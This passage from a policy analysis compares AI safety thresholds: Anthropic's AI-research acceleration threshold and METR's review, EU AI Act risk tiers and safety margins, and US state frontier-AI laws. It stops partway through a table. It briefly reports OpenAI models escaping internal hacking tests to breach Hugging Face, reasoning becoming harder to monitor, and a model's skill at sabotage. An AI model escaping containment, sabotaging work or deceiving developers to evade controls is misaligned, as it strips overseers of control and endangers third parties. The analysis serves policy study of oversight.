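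Crossing the threshold also activates Anthropic's promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant rivals have contained the risk. The clear-lead promise explicitly covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast can count. But with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra already on the market, evidence of such a lead would be hard to find. If a single rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

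Anthropic also lists measures that it plans to take at this threshold whatever its competitors do. It would log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It would also fund unconventional security projects. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further, but it does not unconditionally promise to follow them itself. It recommends that even a developer's chief executive be unable to bypass the rules on using models internally, and that developers treat evidence about a model's safety as suspect if the model helped produce it.

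### Forecasts and observations

A threshold based only on observation would respond late. If Anthropic waited a year to confirm that its pace had doubled, its models' effective compute would have grown 81x, nine times the 9x growth implied by the old trend. Waiting six months would still put effective compute at three times the trend level. At the doubled pace, a safety buffer would also run out in half the time.

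Observation may not give a clear answer either. METR had more access to Anthropic's data than an ordinary outsider would, yet its index estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a later study of public models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

But forecasters can also fail to predict an acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A company that relied on forecasts like these would have judged itself well below the threshold. Outsiders also have more trouble checking forecasts, which depend on plans and unreleased models that the company has good reason to keep secret. A developer could therefore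 predict a slowdown whenever crossing the threshold would be inconvenient.

Using either one as a trigger, as Anthropic does, is better than relying on one alone, provided that responding to a false alarm does little harm. An unnecessary outside review takes weeks of staff time, whereas an unnecessary halt might last months and give competitors the lead. The weakness is that Anthropic both makes the forecast and decides what it implies. Publishing the forecast in numbers, with a date, would let outsiders compare it with later results. The policy also has no procedure for handling a determination that turns out to be wrong.

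### Can outside review correct the company?

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, and by November METR was estimating an acceleration of that kind.

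METR's reading of the August report was also a modest correction. Anthropic had told the public that it was below two, but METR showed that the company's own figures made this a close call. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with much of METR's assessment and thought AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

It is less clear that METR changed Anthropic's decision. The filing that warned of an imminent crossing came out at about the same time as METR's papers. Anthropic made the redactions to those papers, so it had seen them before publication, and they may have influenced the filing. But Anthropic had another reason to be frank, because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. And when Anthropic declared a crossing, it chose grounds that left its August conclusion unchanged.

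The review was also slow. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the report's cut-off date, long enough for effective compute to grow almost fourfold at 81x a year. Anthropic's terms for reviewers had varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered another part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is badly placed to contradict it. For the November papers, METR secured the right to disclose whether redactions had affected its findings.

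The policy did not require METR's November review. Anthropic had concluded that it was below the threshold, so it had no duty to seek outside review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one when the August report came out. This arrangement is circular, because outside review becomes compulsory only after the company decides it has crossed the threshold, and that judgment is the one that most needs checking. A company that wrongly believed it was below the threshold, or preferred to believe so, would never trigger the review that could correct it.

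Anthropic suggests in its policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding responses. One such threshold could require a full outside review as soon as any of the company's main indicators showed progress at 1.5 times the old rate. The indicator that METR put at 1.97 would have triggered the review by August, without anyone having to settle whether the true figure was above or below two. Another threshold could use the test of whether a model can substitute for researchers, which is easier to run than a study of the whole company. If Anthropic had set this threshold at 50%, Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed it with a score of 54.8%. Mythos 5 then scored 4.5 points lower, so the review would need to stay in force after a crossing even if the next model did slightly worse.

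## Risk tiers and safety margins under the EU AI Act

METR could examine Anthropic's claim to be below its threshold only because Anthropic agreed to the examination. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator can question a company's risk assessment whether or not the company thinks it has crossed a threshold. The Act sets only one numerical threshold: it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for companies to define their own limits and keep a safety margin below them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the Act's duties since August 2026.

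### What the 10<sup>25</sup> line triggers

The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A company may train a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sell it, but must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Like a workplace action level, this threshold triggers duties but doesn't prohibit anything.

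The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, and a company that disagrees must wait six months and bring new evidence before asking for a reassessment. Early notice is possible because companies allocate computing power well in advance and so can know that a model will meet the threshold before they finish training it, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

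Suppose a company rents 8,000 chips, each of which performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day and reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after 36 days. If the company approves a 50-day run and starts it immediately, it knows at the outset that the model will meet the threshold, so its notice is due on day 14, about three weeks before the model reaches it.

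A shorter run is harder to judge. A 26-day run uses 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which looks safely below the line. But the engineers may extend the run by 25% if the model is still improving, and later fine-tuning may add another 20%. The total would then be 7.2 × 1.25 × 1.2, or 10.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the engineers' count could also be 10% too low, the company needs an internal line at

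10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1) ≈ 6.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>

or about 22 days of training. Any plan above that should go to the lawyers and safety staff before the run starts.

A company that follows the Code must also have an approved safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. If it learns on day 36 that it has met the threshold, it has at most six weeks to write one.

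The largest developers have little use for such an internal line. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that all frontier models were already above 10<sup>25</sup>, so the important limits for those companies are the ones they write themselves.

### Tiers and margins in the Code of Practice

Nine independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). In the chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, they ask each company to divide every systemic risk into "systemic risk tiers". A company must define its tiers by what a model can do, though it may add estimates of risk or measures of how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached, so a company can't run out of limits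 as its models improve.

Companies must set tiers for four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks they may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't fit. By signing the Code, OpenAI agreed to set tiers for manipulation, although it had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

For each tier, the company describes the safeguards it would need. It also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to state its assumptions. This addresses a weakness of the early compute buffers, whose length in months depended on a growth rate that the policies didn't state.

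The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. It has to include a safety margin, which must take account of three sources of uncertainty:

- the risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model improves;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because of incomplete elicitation or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before;
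- the safeguards may fail, for example because attackers get around them.

The second item is unusually useful because it has a company learn from its own record. If outside testers' scores for its last three models were four, six and eight points higher than its own staff's, the company has a reason to add at least six points to the next score. But the Code gives no formula or minimum for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". Nuclear operators, by contrast, calculate theirs by a method that the regulator has reviewed.

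### Lighter tests and full assessments

A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in its framework. It can base these on time, training compute, stage of development, or changes in how people use the model, such as wider access, new tools or more computation for each answer. Testing after the addition of new tools or computation would catch some of the gains that Anthropic's 4x rule missed.

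If a lighter test or an incident suggests that the risk has changed, the company tests more deeply or repeats the full assessment. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless that model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

A company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead and, if necessary, hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall it. The same duties apply when the company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. This makes the scheme a caution threshold, because the company must respond while the risks are still acceptable.

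### From a tier to a decision

In another example using the invented biology test, a score of 80% marks a tier at which the company requires filters on weapons advice. The company sets a margin of six points for incomplete elicitation, based on its record with earlier models, and five points for improvements before the next full assessment. Two months after release, the company wants to give the model new laboratory software, a change that is one of its trigger points.

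| | Before release | With the new software |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 63% | 70% |
| Allowance for incomplete elicitation | 6 points | 6 points |
| Allowance for later improvements | 5 points | 5 points |
| Score used for the decision | 74% | 81% |
| 80% tier | Not reached | Reached |

The company can release the original model without the filters, but the version with the software needs them even though its measured score is ten points below the tier.

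The third source of uncertainty arises when the company tests the filters. Under its framework, the remaining risk is acceptable if fewer than 2% of attempts to get around the filters succeed. Testers succeed in 1.5% of attempts, but the company doubles the figure to allow for tricks the testers missed. At 3%, the risk is unacceptable and the company can't release the update. Its engineers improve the filters until testers succeed in 0.6% of attempts, which doubles to 1.2%. After another full assessment, the company updates its report and can then release the new version.

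Every number in this example comes from the company. If it had argued that its elicitation had improved and allowed two points instead of six, the second score would have been 77% and the update would have needed no filters.

Each company must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies accepting the risk, gives details of the safety margin and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report can be redacted only where national security law requires it. The company publishes only summaries of its framework and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

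### Enforcement by December 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer is on the list. Euronews (2025) reported Meta's complaint that the Code restricts innovation. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't prove it.

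The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in sales, 3% would be €600 million.

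EU lawmakers have postponed other parts of the Act. Under an amending law called the AI Omnibus, the rules for certain high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

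The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. One way to satisfy the Code on this point is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, gives the final decision to the chief executive.

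The Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code asks for a first report within five days of a company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's models were running in internal tests, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

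It is harder to tell how far companies have changed their frameworks to comply. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety work matched the Code. METR (2025) published a framework template for companies to fill in, based mainly on the Code, with sections on accepting risk and on how long until models reach higher risk tiers. But many companies already had thresholds and safeguards before the Code, so a framework that fits it isn't necessarily a response to it. The AI Office may also receive a fuller framework than the one a company publishes.

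The Code can add to the commitments in a company's own policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but as a signatory of the Code it is still committed not to proceed with a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. How much this constrains Anthropic depends on which risks it accepts, and the Code's rules on acceptance don't stop a company from relying on marginal risk.

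### Who should decide what risk is acceptable?

Critics object that the AI Office is checking companies against limits the companies wrote. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that many apparently technical decisions in a safety assessment are value judgements. For instance, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes. This cautious choice avoids mistaking a refusal for a lack of capability, but OpenAI could have chosen otherwise. OpenAI also released Astra despite finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and better science can't settle how much loss of oversight is tolerable.

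Company discretion also makes assessments hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. They have also paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give vetted users fuller access to a model. If two companies both reported a ten-point margin, the AI Office might be unable to tell which was safer.

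The Code lets a company update its framework at any time, provided that it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. Changes like Google's redefinition of its CBRN level or Anthropic's late change to its security standard could therefore happen under the Code too, but a regulator with the power to demand an explanation would hear about them. Defenders of the Code argue that writing the limits down first is valuable even if the company chooses them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies decide how much risk to tolerate, but overstates the protection when it argues that predefined tiers prevent them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

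The Office also has some grounds for rejecting a weak limit, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. For example, a company whose past tests had underestimated ability by six points would struggle to defend a safety margin of two points.

One argument against fixed official limits is that they would soon be out of date, and the Act's one fixed number supports it. If computing power for leading models grows 4.2x a year, as Anthropic estimated, a threshold that only the largest training runs reach at first will, two years later, cover runs 18 times smaller than the largest. If algorithms also improve 2.8x a year, a model trained two years later with an eighth of the threshold's computation could match an earlier model trained at the threshold, yet not be covered. Limits based on test scores would date quickly too.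 An official limit set at the scores of expert virologists would have covered leading models by 2025. Martino Lena likewise calls it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards.

An official risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, wouldn't become outdated as models improved. But risk estimates are too unreliable for the AI Office to prove that a company had exceeded it.

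The regulator could instead standardise what companies have to disclose. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make value judgements. Companies would explain their choice at each point, and the Office could see which companies were consistently outliers. The Office could go further and ask every company to run the same test and report its safety margin, while letting each company set its own tiers. A two-point margin would then stand out if rivals had margins of six or eight.

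Judging those explanations takes people who can repeat the tests and challenge the assumptions behind them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. METR's team spent eleven weeks examining one threshold at one company.

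## American state laws that hold companies to their own thresholds

California, New York and Illinois use a simpler method than the EU. Each state lets a large AI developer write its own safety framework, including the thresholds, and can fine the developer for breaking it. Officials only have to decide whether the company followed its framework, not how much risk is acceptable, but even compliance can be hard to determine. Less than six weeks after California's law took effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it, and the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required.

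### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the invented company whose 8,000 chips reached the EU threshold in 36 days would need about a year to reach it. Only "large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a framework and follow it.

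| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| What the framework says about thresholds | How the developer approaches defining and assessing them | The same, "in detail" | The same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
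| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | A separate amount for repeat violations |

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) lets the developer decide where to set its thresholds. The developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so the law permits a caution threshold below the limit but doesn't require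 one. The framework must also cover safeguards and how the developer reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

Legislators in two of the states weakened their laws while drafting or amending them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that SB 53 had lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and that its revenue cutoff had risen from $100 million to $500 million. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. The wording of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education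 (RAISE) Act* still goes a little further than California's, because it requires the thresholds to be described "in detail".

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, would bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and give them access to unredacted documents. The auditor would report whether the company has substantially complied, and the company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

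Anthropic's policy requires outside review only after the company decides that it has crossed a threshold. Illinois closes this gap by requiring an audit every year, whatever the company has decided. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company that set the limit on the invented biology test at 95% could pass.

### What counts as an incident

None of the laws treats reaching a caution threshold as an incident. Their definition of an incident covers stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

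A company has to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It also sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. So if a company shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the public may never learn which thresholds the model reached.

The definition also did not cover the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped from internal hacking tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the breach, though it did. In August, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. State attorneys general who demanded answers about the breach relied on older consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General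 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### How a voluntary threshold becomes binding

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company may leave caution thresholds out of its framework, but it must comply with any it includes.

Suppose the company with the invented biology test publishes its rule that the head of testing must tell the committee within two days of a score of 65%. A model scores 68%, and the head of testing waits two weeks to report it. Before 2026 the delay would only have broken a promise, but now it violates state law, even though the model is 12 points below the company's 80% limit and has harmed nobody. A rival that published only the 80% limit could ignore the same score without breaking any rule.

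The law excuses a false statement about safety if it was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception does not cover a company that breaks its own framework, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

A company can still change its threshold. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but nothing in the text requires it to publish first. It could apparently raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 3 March and publish both documents on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the model with the old threshold.

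The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual sales expects a new model to bring in $1 billion a year. A one-week delay would cost it about $19 million in revenue, while the maximum fine for a single violation in California is $1 million. The developer may worry more about bad publicity, or about shareholders suing it for misleading them, than about the fine.

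### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it High for cyber risk as a precaution. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported for Fortune that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards that this rating required. These safeguards are meant to prevent misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

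The disputed rule is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists what must happen when a model has High cybersecurity capability. One item, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", applies to "large-scale internal deployment". The complaint therefore depends more on how OpenAI's own staff used the model than on its release to customers.

That item has no further condition. But the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes what a model could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI wrote in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and it promised to make this explicit in a later version. A spokesperson told Nolan that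 GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The text mostly supports him. In a separate table, the framework calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any field. Because that instruction is in the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI has some room to argue that it covers only autonomous models. But the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make in such a report. If OpenAI thought the model lacked autonomy, that was a poor reason to skip the report, which was the natural place to say so.

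The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in its own hacking tests, and US government testers found the model still making progress after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning multi-stage cyberattacks. Another outside evaluator found the model very good at sabotage when told to attempt it, but rarely deceptive.

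OpenAI applied opposite burdens of proof to hacking and autonomy. It added safeguards against hackers because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous in their hands, but it left out the safeguards against misalignment because it had no evidence of autonomy. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which only reviewed the model's actions afterwards, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the framework did require that report, OpenAI was probably not ready to write it.

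The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the complaint has become public since. So no court has decided how to read an unclear threshold, or whether a company can settle its meaning in a note published with the product.

### Do companies write weaker thresholds when the law enforces them?

The complaint also shows why a company might regret being careful. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, as its framework allowed, the disputed rule would not have applied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A cautious lawyer would respond by removing numbers and deadlines from the plan. A promise to "escalate significant results as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, while one late email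 can break a rule that staff must report a score of 65% within two days.

The best evidence for this effect is OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI names it as its official framework under SB 53, and it also serves as the company's public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI uses the separate Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

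| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers, the upper two defined much like High and Critical |
| Response at the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No response specific to that tier |
| Misalignment safeguards for internal use of a High cyber model | Listed as a requirement | No equivalent rule |
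| Risks with their own thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

The legal document keeps the thresholds but drops most of the fixed responses. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but a prosecutor would find little in the document as specific as the rule in the Midas complaint. If this document was already OpenAI's legal framework in February, the complaint is weaker, because it relied on the other document. OpenAI did not make that argument in its public defence.

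The new document is at least as strong in some areas. It includes tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory, and it discusses harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework had dropped. It also commits OpenAI to safety margins when the company decides whether to accept a risk. The EU Code calls for companies to cover all three, while SB 53 covers loss of control but doesn't mention manipulation or safety margins.

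Anthropic has also separated its compliance framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state's power over a change such as dropping the pause commitment may depend on whether the compliance framework contained the same promise.

There is less evidence that the law has made thresholds vaguer, higher or fewer, and the companies had other reasons to loosen their wording. Anthropic dropped its 6x buffer almost a year before California enacted SB 53, and Google redefined its CBRN threshold a week before. When Anthropic abandoned the pause, it blamed competition and the difficulty of keeping out state hackers. Google added more thresholds below its limits, called tracked capability levels, in April 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

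It is also unclear whether thresholds have moved into private documents. OpenAI's framework never listed the scores that trigger a review. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives one such score, 36.4% on a test of fixing laboratory procedures, the 80th percentile of human experts. But OpenAI writes a new system card for every model, so it can change such a score without revising its framework.

Several parts of the laws limit what a company can gain by splitting its documents. AGORA's text of SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so a company could be penalized for advertising a caution threshold in a voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it. Employees who manage these risks can report violations without retaliation. A company may redact a threshold to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the threshold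 stays in the framework and still binds the company, which must keep the full text for five years. In Illinois, the auditor would also see the redacted threshold.

None of this makes a company write a useful threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then checks their claims. This works only if the claims are specific enough to check. California could require every framework to include at least one threshold below each limit, with a response and a deadline, but let the company choose the numbers. A developer could then no longer reduce its legal risk by omitting the lower threshold. Singer and colleagues also want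 the state to build its capacity for evaluation, get better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

### Limits set by governments

Two reports from late 2026 argue that companies shouldn't make the final decision on the limits. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy, beginning with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. The committee concludes that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government", which answers to Parliament. Britain's AI Security Institute now tests models only with the companies' cooperation and can't compel anyone to act on the results. The committee also says Britain lacks powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The government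 doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as systems become more capable and work with less human direction. For other dangerous capabilities, legislators would give governments powers in advance. Officials could begin by demanding information, tests or safeguards, and go as far as restricting access to computing power. Microsoft sells AI and the computing power to run it, so it has an interest in how such rules are written, though these would also bind Microsoft.

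The early steps in Microsoft's scheme are also caution thresholds, but a government would set them. American companies may get such rules from Congress rather than the states. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, though Congress was deadlocked in August. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

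Official limits would give companies a stronger reason to keep thresholds of their own. If a government banned the release of any model that scored 80% on the invented biology test, a developer would want a warning at 65%, before it spent another $100 million on training. Government testers who see a model just before release can't provide that warning. They would also miss dangers that arise while staff use the model internally, unless the law covered that period too.

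The state would then have less need to punish every missed internal threshold, because it could enforce the limit directly. Microsoft suggests separating mandatory reports of serious incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signals. A caution threshold fits the protected category. A company could set it low and report honestly when a model reached it, without giving a prosecutor evidence for a fine. The state could reserve its penalties for companies that concealed the warning or exceeded the limit.

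## What the cases share and where they differ

Regulators set the limits in factories and nuclear plants, while AI companies mostly set their own. The table compares the nine cases on who sets the limits and on five other points.

| Case | What is measured | Who sets the limit | Basis of the buffer | What the line triggers | Who may move the line | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace and nuclear safety | Exposure, or a reactor variable such as pressure | Regulators | Half the limit, by judgement; for reactors, a calculation of instrument error and response time | Measurements and health checks; automatic shutdown | Regulators; nuclear operators, by a reviewed method | Routinely |
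| First compute buffers | Effective compute and test results | The company | 6x, to cover the time between tests | Safeguards or a pause | The company, at Anthropic with board approval | None reported |
| Google's alert thresholds | Test results and, since April 2026, expert opinion | Google | "Marginally" below the critical level, no number | Closer assessment and a response plan | Google | By at least four models |
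| Anthropic's weapons threshold | Test scores and a trial of attack planning | Anthropic | "Sufficiently far below", no number | Stricter safeguards | Anthropic | Treated as reached in May 2025 |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | Automated tests, then expert study | OpenAI | No buffer promised | Committee review, then safeguards | OpenAI | High from July 2025, Critical in September 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines | Threat scenarios, with test scores as a proxy | The laboratory | A scenario that could lead to the red-line outcome | Safeguards and controlled release, but developers need not act | The laboratory | By most of 18 models, for persuasion |
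| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Pace of AI progress, or ability to replace researchers | Anthropic | No separate lower line | Outside review in some cases | Anthropic | Declared met in November 2026, on a forecast |
| EU AI Act and Code | Training compute; tiers of capability | EU law for compute, companies for tiers | "Appropriate" to three kinds of uncertainty | Legal duties; added safeguards near a tier | Companies, for tiers, if they tell the AI Office | Compute line by all frontier models; tiers not public |
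| American state laws | Whatever the company's framework specifies | The company | None required | Whatever the framework promises, with fines for breaking it | The company, with notice within 30 days | Disputed in one complaint, no ruling |

Only the nuclear engineers calculated their buffer from measured errors. The one number that AI companies chose, 6x, lasted thirteen months at Anthropic.

Crossing a threshold has so far led to reviews, extra safeguards and delays of a few weeks. No company in these cases abandoned a finished model because the model had reached a threshold set in advance. (OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a reason that its thresholds don't cover.) This isn't a failure, since caution thresholds aren't meant to stop releases, but the cases don't show whether a company would comply with a threshold that required it to give up a product.

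### False alarms and misses

A caution threshold set far below the limit will flag many harmless models, while one set close to the limit will miss some dangerous ones. How many of each depends on how accurate the test is.

Suppose scores on the invented biology test fall within ten points of a model's true level 95% of the time, which means a standard deviation of about five points. Over several years, a company tests 100 models. Ten are dangerous, with a true level at the limit of 80%. The other 90 are harmless, with a true level of 65%. Each dangerous model the company misses causes $100 million of expected harm.

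Each of the last two columns adds the harm from misses to the money spent on false alarms. An alert triggers a $200,000 review in one column and a $50 million halt in the other.

| Alert score | Dangerous models missed, of 10 | Harmless models flagged, of 90 | Total cost with a review | Total cost with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
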